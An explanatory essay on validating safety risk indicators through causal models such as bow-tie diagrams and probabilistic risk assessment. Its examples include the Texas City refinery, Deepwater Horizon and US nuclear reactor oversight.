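# Justifying risk indicators through causal models instead of outcome correlations

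## Why justify a risk indicator by its causes rather than its track record?

A risk indicator is a quantity people measure to judge how close a system is to a harmful event. For example, refineries count leaks, hospitals count medication errors, and banks count overdue loans. Anyone who relies on an indicator needs a reason to think it is related to the harm. The usual reason is its track record, meaning that places with bad numbers later suffered more harm than places with good ones. Justifying an indicator by measuring this correlation is called outcome validation.

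Catastrophes seldom leave such a record. A refinery may run for decades without a major explosion. AI companies test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon, but nobody has a series of AI-assisted attacks to compare the scores with. Safety engineers, and lately AI developers, therefore justify many of their indicators with a causal model, an explicit account of the steps or controls through which a source of danger leads, or fails to lead, to harm. They argue that an indicator is valid because it measures one of those steps or controls. This approach, called mechanistic justification, is much older than AI, and people still dispute whether it solves the problem of validation or only shifts it to the causal model.

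### Leading, lagging and valid

Safety professionals sort indicators into leading and lagging ones. Users expect a leading indicator, such as the number of safety valves overdue for inspection, to change before harm occurs. A lagging indicator counts harms or failures that have already happened, such as injuries per year. The distinction is less clear than it sounds. According to *Leading Safety Indicators* (2019), a guide from the American gas-pipeline industry group INGAA, "leading indicator" has no single definition. In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins found three conflicting rules in the British safety regulator's guide to the subject. An alarm that fails a routine test counts as a leading indicator under the guide's formal definition, but as a lagging one under its distinction between inputs and outcomes.

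Neither label is enough to show whether the number is any good. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes several kinds of validity from measurement theory and applies them to tests of AI systems. Predictive validity is the extent to which a score predicts a later outcome. A university entrance exam has it if applicants with higher marks go on to earn better degrees. Content validity is the extent to which a test covers the full range of what it is meant to assess. A driving test that consists only of parking lacks it, even if the examiner marks the parking fairly. Construct validity, the broadest of the three, is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An arithmetic test full of long word problems may lack it because it may really measure reading.

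Outcome validation establishes predictive validity directly. A mechanistic justification must rely on the other two kinds of validity, so the indicator must measure the step it stands for, and the model must cover the important ways the harm can happen. Neither requirement can be assumed to hold. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public AI benchmarks that found none testing a model's ability to evade human oversight.

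### Where harms are frequent

Construction work injures enough people for outcome validation to be practical. Salas and Hallowell (2016), in *Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators*, studied 261 contractors in oil and gas construction, with more than 60,000 data points between them. One of their outcomes was the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR:

TRIR = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

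A recordable injury is, roughly, one that needs more than first aid, and 200,000 hours is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The other outcome was a rate of injury severity. Salas and Hallowell used factor analysis, which condenses many overlapping measures into a few underlying ones, and then regression to predict a contractor's injury rate from its safety practices. The prediction relied on three factors, which Salas's dissertation, *Leading Indicators of Oil and Gas Construction Safety* (2015), lists as risk management during ongoing work, workforce engagement and monitoring, and non-routine safety actions.

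The computed TRIR correlated with the actual TRIR at 0.7251, and the computed severity rate with the actual one at 0.5338. Squaring these correlations shows that the models account for about 53 per cent of the variation in injury rates and 28 per cent in severity rates. The models also fitted new contractor data reasonably well, which matters because a regression can always find some pattern in the data used to build it. *Testing the associations between leading and lagging indicators* (2019), a larger comparison covering 2,198 construction contractors, also found that safety management scores were related to injury rates. In the wider literature, Alruqi's *Predicting Construction Safety Performance* describes the relationships between leading and lagging indicators as inconsistent, which researchers can discover only where there are outcomes to count.

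Four years later the same two researchers, with others, took apart the yardstick itself. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, point out that a firm with one injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.00, but that the 95 per cent confidence interval around it runs from 0.18 to 5.66. Monthly records from ten construction organisations led them to conclude that TRIR is 96 to 98 per cent random, that it takes more than 100 months of data to forecast anything, and that it has no discernible association with deaths. (They give the size of their dataset as 3.26 trillion worker-hours over 15 years. That would take more than 100 million full-time workers, so the figure must be a slip, though the monthly analysis does not depend on it.)

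The two results can both be true, because the 2016 study related safety practices to injury rates, while the 2020 study tested whether a firm's past injury rate predicts its future one. Still, that much noise is a reason to treat the 0.7251 with caution, and the missing link to deaths limits what it can support. Salas and Hallowell validated their factors as predictors of recordable injuries, and that validation does not extend to anything worse.

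### Where the events run out

On 23 March 2005, during the start-up of a unit at BP's Texas City refinery, a drum overfilled with flammable liquid, which shot out of the stack and exploded (US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board [CSB], 2025). The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

The refinery had been doing very well by the measure BP watched most closely, its recordable injury rate. Before the explosion, that rate was a third of the industry average. In July 2004, the refinery's managers presented a "best ever" rate to the visiting chief executive for refining. According to the CSB's 2007 final report, BP's refining executives had considered intervening at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved.

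The mistake was to confuse two kinds of hazard. Personal safety hazards, such as falls, trips and vehicle accidents, mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety hazards come from what the plant does with its materials, and they lead to toxic releases, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. Most injuries come from personal hazards, so an injury rate mostly measures how well a company manages those. Hopkins remarks that nobody in the airline industry would use an airline's lost-time injury rate to judge whether its aircraft are safe. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel, found that BP had made the same mistake at all five of its American refineries.

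The panel partly blamed BP's reliance on lagging instead of leading indicators. Hopkins thinks this diagnosis is wrong, and the panel's own recommendations support him. The indicator it most wanted BP to adopt was a lagging one, a combined count of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries. Injury rates failed at Texas City because the injuries they counted had different causes from process accidents, and a leading indicator of trips and falls would have failed for the same reason.

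BP did track a number tied to the causes of explosions. A loss of containment is any unplanned escape of material from the equipment, and Texas City recorded 399 of them in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, a rise of 52 per cent. In hindsight the rise looks like a warning, but the only outcome evidence for it is one explosion at one refinery. Another process safety figure from the same refinery improved over those years. By BP's count, the number of pressure safety valves overdue for inspection fell from 1,191 in 2002 to 263 in 2004. A manager who had both figures could not have used the history of explosions at Texas City to decide which to trust.

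Hopkins argues that harm itself is the best indicator of safety when enough events occur in a period to give a meaningful rate. By his figure, Chinese coal mines killed well over 10,000 miners a year. If the mines doubled their safety audits and the deaths continued, no one would say that safety had improved. An industry has a meaningful death rate, and a very large company may have one, but a single site can go years without a death. Major explosions are rarer still. Pooling many sites would give more events to count but would probably help little, because the Baker panel found that process accidents often have unrelated causes, which makes past accidents a poor guide to the next.

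Correlating indicators with outcomes fails when the outcomes are too rare, as *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) shows. The study surveyed employees of a multinational manufacturer about safety at their sites and matched 7,728 answers from 62 sites with each site's incidents in the year before and the year after. Sites whose workers agreed that they did "a good job of routine housekeeping" had fewer mid-level environmental releases in the following year, with a correlation of −0.42. This result calls for some caution because it is one of 96 correlations between survey items and releases. Seven of them pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, and chance alone would produce about five. Housekeeping accounts for four of the seven, which makes it more believable than the other items. The company's most severe class of incident, which included property damage above $150,000,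 was so rare that the study had to leave it out, even though that threshold is far below the damage at Texas City.

### The argument from mechanism

Hopkins's advice for rare harms is to move upstream along the chain of events that precede the accident, but only as far as it takes to find something countable. At a refinery that usually means leaks. The Baker panel's reason for caring about them is a single remark, that an accident becomes possible once hydrocarbons "get outside the pipe". It cites no correlation. The remark is a mechanistic justification in miniature, and written out in full it has three parts:

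1. The harm arises through these steps. (Flammable material escapes, it forms a cloud, the cloud ignites, and people are close by.)
2. The indicator measures one of them. (The refinery counts the escapes.)
3. So a change in the indicator changes the risk.

The first two claims are premises about the world, and each needs its own evidence. The third is the conclusion, which follows from them only with additional assumptions.

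Premise 1 contains two claims. The first is that every link in the model holds, where a link is a step from one state or event to the next. For example, escaped vapour must actually be able to reach an ignition source. The second is that the model is complete, meaning that it includes every important path to the harm. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. An engineer can confirm each link from leak to explosion by experiment and still have overlooked a vessel that can burst without leaking first.

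Premise 2 is a matter of construct validity, and it fails more easily than it seems to. A valve whose inspection is overdue may work perfectly, and one that a technician inspected on time may have failed the test. Hopkins ranks a control's failures in use above measures of safety activity, because a failure in use means that a potential accident has already got past one of the defences. By that reasoning, the 607 leaks at Texas City deserved more weight than the shrinking backlog of valves. Incentives make the premise even less likely to hold. Hopkins notes that managers who earn credit for the number of people trained can shorten the course and train more of them, which improves the indicator without improving the step it stands for. Pay affected the figures at Texas City, where the share of process safety action items that staff completed fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in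 2004. The refinery's process safety manager told the CSB that the decline began after the bonus formula stopped including the measure in 2003.

The conclusion assumes that everything else stays the same. Suppose that explosions per year equal the number of leaks, *n*, times the chance that a leak ends in an explosion, *p*. A 52 per cent rise in *n* then raises the risk by 52 per cent, provided that *p* is constant. If most of the extra leaks are drips, *p* falls and the risk hardly changes. If explosions can also happen in a second way, at a rate *s*, the total is *n* × *p* + *s*, and the leak count carries no information about *s*. So people can use the argument to work out whether an indicator should raise or lower the risk well before they can work out by how much.

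Researchers can sometimes check an indicator justified by its causes against outcomes. *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that uncontrolled releases of high energy cause serious injuries and deaths. Its indicator is the share of hazards above 1,500 joules, such as a suspended load or a fall from more than four feet, that have a safeguard which directly targets the energy and works even if someone makes an unrelated mistake. Across 31 utility and construction organisations, a higher share was associated with lower rates of serious injury and death over extended periods. The indicator was chosen on causal grounds and the outcome data then supported it, which is about as good as the evidence gets. This check was possible because the 31 organisations together had enough serious injuries to compare.

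Process safety has little comparable evidence. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) reviewed the field in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* They found few published empirical studies, most indicators not "solid" enough, and no demonstrated connection between leading and lagging indicators. If such a connection exists, they expect it to come from the bow-tie, a diagram in which accident scenarios run from left to right through one central event to their consequences.

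## How does a bow-tie diagram justify an indicator?

In a bow-tie diagram, lines from several possible causes converge on a central event, and lines to its possible consequences fan out on the other side. Each line has barriers, which are technical, human or organisational measures that can interrupt a path to harm. The diagram justifies an indicator by showing which barrier the indicator measures and what could follow if that barrier failed. Engineers can draw the diagram even for a plant that has never had an accident.

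### Drawing the bow-tie

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) includes a simple bow-tie for the oil well that blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. An analyst would build it in six steps:

1. Name the hazard, which is the source of danger. At Macondo it was oil and gas under high pressure below the seabed.
2. Choose the central event, the point at which people lose control of the hazard. The Board chose a "kick" (an inflow of oil and gas into the well) that gets into the riser, the long pipe between the wellhead and the rig. Once oil and gas are that far up, no robust barrier can keep them from the rig floor.
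3. On the left, list the threats that could bring the central event about. The Board lists four, including unsuitable drilling mud and a mistake while temporarily sealing the well.
4. On the right, list the consequences. One is a blowout that catches fire, and another is a blowout that does not ignite but releases oil into the Gulf of Mexico.
5. Place the barriers on each line. Between the sealing mistake and the kick come the cement at the bottom of the well, the weight of the drilling mud, the alertness of the crew and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can close the well. Between the kick and the blowout come equipment that diverts the gas, controls on sources of ignition and the blowout preventer's emergency systems.
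6. Add whatever could degrade each barrier, along with the safeguard against it. Cement may fail to seal, so the crew tests it. The blowout preventer may fail when the crew needs it, so the rig's owner inspects and maintains it.

A sealing mistake leads to a blowout only if every barrier on its line in the diagram fails. The other threats have partly different barriers, so good readings on one line don't show that all the barriers on another line work.

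The diagram also has an implicit time scale. *Improving Pallet Mover Safety in the Manufacturing Industry* (van Nunen, Swuste and colleagues, 2018) points out that barriers on the left can be inadequate for weeks or months before the central event, whereas the events on the right usually take hours or minutes. Managers therefore have time to act on an indicator from the left side. *Unravelling the Gordian knot of leading indicators* (Bayramova, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual reading, in which information from before the central event is leading and the outcomes are lagging. Near misses do not fit this rule, because a slip without injury is both a lagging sign of poor housekeeping and a leading sign of a worse fall to come.

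### From barriers to indicators

Van Nunen and colleagues applied the method to pallet movers, low electric trucks that carry goods around factories and can weigh well over two tonnes when loaded. The Belgian plant they studied had about 300 staff and eight recordable accidents in 2015 and 2016, three of which involved a pallet mover. Three accidents are too few to validate an indicator, even though the harm was quite ordinary. The company investigated only accidents that had already happened, and it mostly responded by warning and retraining the operators.

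The researchers built their bow-ties from the literature, Belgian and Dutch accident data, and the plant's documents and accident analyses. They also used 127 safety notifications, of which 93 reported unsafe conditions and only nine reported accidents. They observed the work and interviewed 25 operators, five team leaders, three safety staff and two managers. The operators each talked on the job for about fifteen minutes about what got in their way, what had nearly gone wrong and which accidents they thought most likely.

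The result was seven hazards, such as the load, the truck's speed and the layout of the workspace, which could lead to three central events: an unstable load, a loss of control or a breakdown. The tables record which kind of evidence supports each entry. The finding that rain and condensation made the floor wet appeared only in the fieldwork, and the idea of limiting the trucks' speed came only from the literature. These differences are a good reason to consult several sources, but also a reason to doubt that six were enough.

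The researchers then attached indicators to the barriers themselves and to what van Nunen and colleagues call management delivery systems, the routines that keep barriers working. For example, an emergency stop is a barrier whose delivery system is its maintenance. In one scenario specific to the plant, worn drain valves on large containers of liquid leaked and made the floor slippery, so trucks took longer to brake. Possible barriers included buying better containers, removing leaking ones, cleaning up spills and sandblasting the floor to improve its grip.

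van Nunen, Swuste and colleagues (2019), in *Developing Leading Safety Indicators for Occupational Safety Based on the Bow-Tie Method*, give examples of targets, such as fewer than 5 per cent of containers leaking and 100 per cent of operators trained. The two figures are not equally close to the harm. A leaking container puts liquid on the floor, while training affects the risk only if it covers the right things and operators then drive differently. The researchers acknowledge this by putting the training indicators in order. A high share of trained operators counts for little, they write, if the course does not suit the plant or its quality is poor.

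Both papers show how to derive an indicator from a bow-tie diagram. Neither checks whether accidents at the plant fell afterwards, so they leave open whether the indicators track the risk.

### A pair of indicators for every barrier

Hopkins found three conflicting rules for what counts as leading in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), the guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive usually called HSG254. The guide also offers a partial remedy by recommending a leading and a lagging indicator for each important barrier. It calls a barrier a "risk control system" and defines the term broadly enough to include an inspection programme, which van Nunen and colleagues would class as a management delivery system.

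The method has six steps. First, a company appoints someone to lead the work. Second, it decides what can go wrong and where. Third, it identifies the control systems that should prevent each scenario, defines success for each system, and sets a lagging indicator to show whether the system is achieving it. Fourth, it picks out the parts of each system that must work every time and sets leading indicators for them. Fifth, it collects the data, and sixth, it reviews the whole set of indicators every few years.

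For plant inspection and maintenance, success could mean that no safety-critical equipment fails because of worn parts. The lagging indicator counts such failures, and the leading indicator is the percentage of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule. Senior managers set a tolerance, the level at which a bad figure must be reported to them. According to the guide, the person responsible for the inspections must not set it.

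The Health and Safety Executive calls this pairing "dual assurance". It helps with validation because the lagging indicator does not have to involve an injury, or even a leak. Worn-out parts are far more common than explosions, so a company may see enough of them to learn whether its inspections prevent them. This would validate one link of the model against outcomes, but the company still relies on the diagram for the link from worn-out parts to explosions.

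According to HSG254, if the leading indicators are good but the lagging one is bad, the control system is probably ineffective. In the opposite case, HSG254 concludes that the company is probably measuring something too far from the control that matters. This second diagnosis is dangerous for barriers that are seldom needed. An emergency valve that wasn't needed this year has a clean record whatever its condition, so a manager who dismissed its poor inspection results as irrelevant would be ignoring the only warning that it might fail.

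Shell's Nigerian subsidiary had the opposite mismatch between leading and lagging indicators. Maduabuchi (2018), in *Development of Process Safety Leading Indicators for Major Hazard Installation*, reports that the company had drawn its leading indicators from bow-ties and was scoring well on them, with 96 to 98 per cent compliance on safety-critical preventive maintenance. The lagging indicators, which counted "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" events, had not improved to match, and some incidents were repeats of earlier ones. Shell's *Process safety* defines Tier 1 events as the releases with the greatest actual consequences, or above a set quantity, and Tier 2 events as lesser ones. When the company reviewed its leading indicators, it found that some sites could not relate most of them to their daily work and that a few of the indicators were encouraging the wrong behaviour.

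Maduabuchi's team reviewed ten years of incidents. The first pass was of little use because investigators had mostly recorded what was missing, such as training or a proper risk assessment. The team then asked what had to be true for each incident to happen, which Maduabuchi calls causal reasoning. In one case, field staff had been working from plant drawings that nobody had updated after modifications. The team derived an indicator from this finding, the number of drawings that still lacked a final corrected version more than three months after a modification was finished. The team developed 20 such indicators and piloted them at seven facilities. Maduabuchi credits them with a fall of more than 40 per cent in Tier 1 and Tier 2 events in 2017.

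That result is weak evidence. Maduabuchi gives no event counts and no comparison group, and a company that changes its indicators after a bad run can expect some improvement anyway. The counts were probably small too, since Shell as a whole reported only 63 such events in 2023. The earlier failure is more informative. The bow-ties may have been incomplete, with no line for out-of-date drawings, or they may have had the right barriers but on-time maintenance was a poor measure of whether those barriers worked. Either fault would produce excellent scores alongside recurring incidents. The repair also depended on a decade of incidents, which operators trying to prevent a plant's first disaster do not have.

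The second fault occurred at Texas City. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, technicians there tested a critical high-level alarm every six months by pushing its float up with a metal rod. This method hid a defect in the float, and the alarm did not sound on the day of the explosion. A count of completed alarm tests would have been perfect despite the defect. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, advises that leading measures give managers a chance to act early but are "not predictive of the future".

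### Multiplying the barriers

With a number for each barrier, a bow-tie can also show how much an indicator matters. A common method is layers of protection analysis, which starts from how often a threat arises and multiplies by the chance that each barrier fails when needed:

accidents per year = threats per year × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

Suppose that a threat arises 0.1 times a year and that three barriers fail with probabilities 0.1, 0.01 and 0.05. Multiplying these four numbers gives 0.000005 accidents a year, or five in a million years. If an indicator then shows the first barrier failing half its tests, its failure probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the risk rises fivefold, to 25 accidents in a million years.

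The fivefold increase does not depend on the other three numbers, because they cancel out when one risk is divided by the other. An engineer with only a vague idea of how often the threat arises can still say that the risk from it has risen fivefold. This calculation is the strongest support a bow-tie can give an indicator, and it requires no accident records. Nuclear power plants have quantified accident models that extend this kind of calculation to the whole plant.

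The calculation is only as reliable as its assumption that the barriers fail independently. In the Board's account of the method, a barrier can be included only if it is independent of the threat and of the other barriers, is effective when it functions as designed, and can be audited. Training and procedures often do not qualify, because a lapse in either may start the accident. Many of the pallet-mover indicators measure training and procedures.

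A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several barriers which people assumed would fail independently. Suppose that, each time the threat arises, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that one cause has disabled all three barriers. That adds 0.1 × 0.001 accidents a year, or 100 in a million years, to the previous five.

| Situation | Independent failures only | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
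| First barrier fails 1 time in 10 | 5 per million years | about 105 per million years |
| First barrier fails 1 time in 2 | 25 per million years | about 125 per million years |

The decline of the first barrier now raises the total risk by about 19 per cent instead of 400 per cent. Making that barrier perfect would remove only five of the 105 accidents. The indicator is as accurate as before, but it measures a small part of the total risk.

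Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal the common cause. A company could test all three together, but it would need about 3,000 tests without a joint failure to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of one was below 0.1 per cent. Engineers therefore have to find common causes mainly by reasoning about what could make the barriers fail together.

### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

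On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well blew out, killing 11 people and injuring 17. The last resort in its blowout preventer was a blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. If an explosion severed the connections to the rig, an automatic "deadman" system was meant to close the ram. The system had two control pods, blue and yellow, and either could close the ram alone. If each pod independently failed one time in ten, both would fail one time in a hundred.

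Investigators later found wiring faults in both pods. In the blue pod, the fault had drained a battery it needed. In the yellow pod, someone had wired a critical valve so that its two coils, each meant to back up the other, pulled in opposite directions. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board believes the yellow pod worked that day only because a second battery had also run down, which disabled one coil and let the other open the valve. Some other investigations reached different conclusions, and the Board presents its account as the most likely one.

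The two faults were different, but they went unnoticed for much the same reason. The manufacturer's factory test, which checks both computer systems in each pod separately, would have caught either one. On the rig, however, the weekly tests covered the parts used in everyday drilling, and neither regulations nor industry guidance called for a test of the deadman. Under the American Petroleum Institute's later standard, crews do test it, by cutting off power and hydraulic pressure and checking whether the sequence completes. Because the sequence completes if a single pod works, a rig can pass every test without having a working backup.

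In the Board's reconstruction, the ram did close, but the drill pipe had buckled and was off-centre, so the blades cut only part of it. This was a common-cause failure because every emergency system that relied on the blind shear ram had to cut the same bent pipe, whichever pod sent the signal. Two days later, responders used a remotely operated vehicle to trigger the ram by another route, but the well kept flowing.

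The pipe probably bent because another barrier had worked. Minutes before the explosion, the crew had closed a pipe ram, which sealed the space around the drill pipe and stopped the flow. Above the seal, the pressure inside the pipe was then much higher than the pressure outside, and the difference probably buckled the pipe. When the shear ram, the next barrier, closed, it punctured the pipe and let the oil and gas out again. Engineers already knew about this kind of buckling in pipelines and well casings, but the well-control manuals of both BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, recommended switching to the pipe ram, which could make such buckling more likely.

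### What the diagram leaves out

A bow-tie cannot easily show such an interaction, because each barrier is a separate box that either holds or fails. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* describes the traditional picture of an accident as a chain of failures, each leading directly to the next. For example, water gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and under enough pressure the tank may explode. The pipe ram at Macondo does not fit this picture, because it did not fail. Leveson's own models treat accidents as a problem of control instead.

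A bow-tie diagram also leaves out feedback. Its lines run from left to right, so they don't show how an indicator affects the people it measures, as in Hopkins's example of the shortened training courses. A bow-tie would not have predicted the wrong behaviour that Maduabuchi found at the Nigerian sites.

The diagram also shows the system at a single moment, although safety often declines gradually. Bayramova and colleagues describe a grey area in which conditions are no longer safe but no accident has happened yet, and people can feel secure and pay less attention. If falling budgets or the loss of experienced staff cause the decline, several barriers may weaken together, and multiplying their separate failure rates will understate the risk.

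Defenders of the method reasonably reply that models of whole organisations, including Leveson's, are often too general for practical use, as van Nunen and colleagues argue. A bow-tie identifies problems a supervisor can act on, such as a leaking container. Van Nunen and colleagues also count the slow decline of barriers as part of the bow-tie, and monthly indicators on each barrier would record much of that decline. Their version also helps in looking for common causes, because it shows which management systems support which barriers. They recommend indicators for training partly because training appears in many scenarios, so improving it brings a larger gain in safety. For the same reason, one bad course could weaken barriers across the diagram.

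These replies work for dangers that somebody has thought to include. Transocean assessed the rig's major hazards in 2003, listed a component failure in the blowout preventer among them, recorded the protections and judged the risks tolerable. It did not consider that the preventer might face conditions beyond its design. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the rig used 6⅝-inch drill pipe, which the blind shear ram could not reliably cut. Staff could work around this by cutting the pipe with a stronger ram first, but the deadman could not. During those weeks, the deadman could not have reliably sealed the well even if all its components had passed their tests.

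## How have nuclear regulators tied indicator thresholds to an accident model?

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most developed example of indicators based on a quantified accident model. Since 2000, its Reactor Oversight Process has rated every American power reactor green, white, yellow or red on a set of indicators. The NRC calculated some of the boundaries between colours from models of how a reactor's core could overheat and melt. A plant that crosses a boundary into a worse colour gets more attention from inspectors, even if it is far from an accident.

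### From failure rates to core damage

These models come from probabilistic risk assessment, which takes the bow-tie method of multiplying barrier failure probabilities and extends it to a whole plant. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full-scale example. An analyst starts from an initiating event, such as the loss of grid power, and draws an event tree, which branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. For each system, the analyst also draws a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that would cause it.

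Suppose that a plant loses the grid once in 20 years and has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails 5 per cent of the time. Independent failures would disable both 0.25 per cent of the time. If a shared cause, such as bad fuel, disables both another 0.75 per cent of the time, the total is 1 per cent. Suppose also that one time in ten the staff cannot restore power before the core overheats. The sequence then contributes

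0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005

core damage accidents a year, or one in 20,000 years. The sum over all sequences is the core damage frequency. An indicator that measures one of the inputs, such as how often the diesels fail, therefore has a calculable effect on the total.

### Where the colours come from

According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the agency set the boundary between green and white from past plant data rather than from the accident model, so that about 95 per cent of plants had values in the green. The two higher boundaries come from the model where possible. White turns to yellow at the value that would raise core damage frequency by one in 100,000 per reactor-year, and yellow turns to red at the value that would raise it by one in 10,000. The one in 100,000 figure comes from the agency's rules on changes to a plant's licence, which do not allow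 a larger increase.

The simplest indicator to follow through all its thresholds is the number of unplanned scrams, or rapid shutdowns of the reactor:

scram rate = scrams in the past year × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor ran

A reactor that runs 80 per cent of the time runs for about 7,000 hours a year. A reactor with three scrams in 8,000 hours would score 2.6, which is green.

| Boundary | Scram rate | Basis |
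|---|---|---|
| Green to white | above 3 | past spread of industry performance |
| White to yellow | above 6 | model: core damage frequency up by 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Yellow to red | above 25 | model: core damage frequency up by 1 in 10,000 a year |

The figure of 6 is a rough one. *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (Travers, 1999), the staff paper that proposed the system, gives results for about two dozen plant models. Analysts raised the scram rate in each model until core damage frequency had risen by one in 100,000. This took 4.5 scrams a year at one plant and 70 at another. The staff chose a number near the bottom of the range, so a yellow rating means that the added risk could be this high at some plants but would be much lower at many others.

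A plant would need a scram about every 12 days of operation to exceed the red threshold of 25. Travers calls that level "realistically unachievable", so in practice the scram indicator has only three colours.

In its own runs, the NRC raised only the rates of common events that cause scrams. It held constant the rates of rare ones, such as a break in a cooling pipe or the loss of the grid, because each contributes so much more risk. The industry's runs, which produced both the 4.5 and the 70, also raised the rate of grid losses, and Travers gives the 4.5 less weight for that reason. The NRC expects to send inspectors after any rare event anyway. Leaving rare events to inspectors is sensible, but it means that the scram count tracks a frequent and fairly mild source of risk.

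### Thresholds without a model

The agency had no usable link to core damage for several indicators. For example, it set the limit on radioactivity in the cooling water from the plants' operating rules and the limit on unplanned power changes from the industry average plus one standard deviation, and neither indicator has a red band.

The threshold for emergency drills shows how rough the substitutes can be. Staff must make at least 90 per cent of the key decisions correctly to stay in the green band. The NRC arrived at 90 by taking a past success rate of 96 per cent, subtracting a "standard deviation" of 9.7 points and rounding up. It calculated the deviation as the square root of the success rate, a method it concedes may not be rigorous. The result is not a standard deviation, because it changes if the rate is written as 0.96 instead of 96. The indicator also failed to reflect the many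 concerns that inspectors had in 1998 about emergency preparedness at the Clinton plant in Illinois, where drill results for the previous four years were outstanding.

The NRC also checked its indicators against the judgements of its senior managers, who had already classed 17 reactors as superior, average, declining or in need of close watching. The indicators separated the best reactors from the worst but did poorly in the middle. Unplanned power changes and safety system failures matched the managers' judgements most closely, even though the NRC could not tie these two indicators directly to risk data. The check tested the indicators only against the regulator's own opinions of the plants, because none of the 17 reactors had had a core damage accident.

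The NRC's outside advisers endorsed the system but disagreed about the thresholds. In the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2000), some members argued that a limit which 95 per cent of plants already meet is too lax to give early warning. Others found it acceptable because the industry's overall performance was acceptable. A third group wanted separate thresholds for each plant because every plant has its own risk profile. The spread from 4.5 to 70 scrams supports the third group's view. The NRC later moved closer to that view by replacing its indicators of safety-system downtime with an index that takes more account of each plant's risk.

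### Scoring an accident that did not happen

The NRC also runs its models on real incidents through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979. It enters the failures observed at a plant into the event tree and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The NRC (1999) calls the result a conditional core damage probability. In the invented plant above, losing the grid and both diesels would score 0.1, the chance that the staff could not restore power in time. The NRC currently counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million.

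On 22 March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor, and operators used pumps meant for other purposes to keep its core covered with water. In the programme's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) treated the lost equipment as failed and estimated the probability of core damage with the remaining equipment at 0.39.

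Their report drew on 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979, of which 169 qualified as precursors. From these they estimated that American reactors had suffered core damage at a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per thousand reactor-years. For a fleet of 70 reactors, that would mean an accident every three to eight years. Most of the estimate came from three events. One was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which counted as a full accident. The others were the Browns Ferry fire and an incident at Rancho Seco in California, where a dropped light bulb cut power to instruments and led to a loss of cooling water to the steam generators. American reactors had run for 432 reactor-years in the period, so the three events contributed

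(1 + 0.39 + 0.25) ÷ 432 = 0.0038

or 3.8 of the 4.5 accidents per thousand reactor-years in the upper estimate.

The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) replied within months that the estimate was 30 times too high. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136 Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, set out the two sides' figures for the NRC, where Minogue was head of research:

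| | Precursor report | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Core damage per thousand reactor-years | 4.5 | 0.76 |

INPO gave more credit for repairs, backup equipment that the event trees had left out, and operators' ability to improvise. It also included improvements made after the accidents. It counted Three Mile Island as about a quarter of an accident by spreading it over some 1,500 reactor-years, but it did not search the additional years for other precursors. Minogue concluded that the factor of 30 came from leaving out Three Mile Island and adding the other probabilities, and that a proper comparison gave a factor of four to seven.

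The report did contain errors. Dairyland Power, which ran a small plant at La Crosse in Wisconsin, pointed out that the authors had misunderstood its cooling systems, and correcting the mistake cut the score of one event from 0.018 to about 0.00012. INPO's decision to give credit for later improvements is harder to defend, because the report explicitly estimated the risk in past years. The two sides' estimates for Browns Ferry differed by a factor of more than 100, and the outcome could not settle which was right, because the core had a 61 per cent chance of staying intact under one estimate and a 99.6 per cent chance under the other.

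The accident record was little more help, because one meltdown in 432 reactor-years is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate between about 0.06 and 13 per thousand reactor-years. That range includes the precursor report's 4.5, INPO's 0.76 and the 0.3 that Minogue took as the average of published risk assessments.

### Which parts of the model experience tests

Precursors are good evidence about the early steps of an accident because plants lose grid power, pumps fail to start and valves stick open often enough for analysts to count these events. Many of the frequencies and failure rates derived in the precursor report were within a factor of ten of those in the Reactor Safety Study. The data could also show where engineers had misjudged a system. An earlier study had ranked the backup feedwater systems at some Westinghouse plants as rather reliable, but a reviewer found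 that those plants had supplied more than half the incident reports used to estimate the failure rate for such systems.

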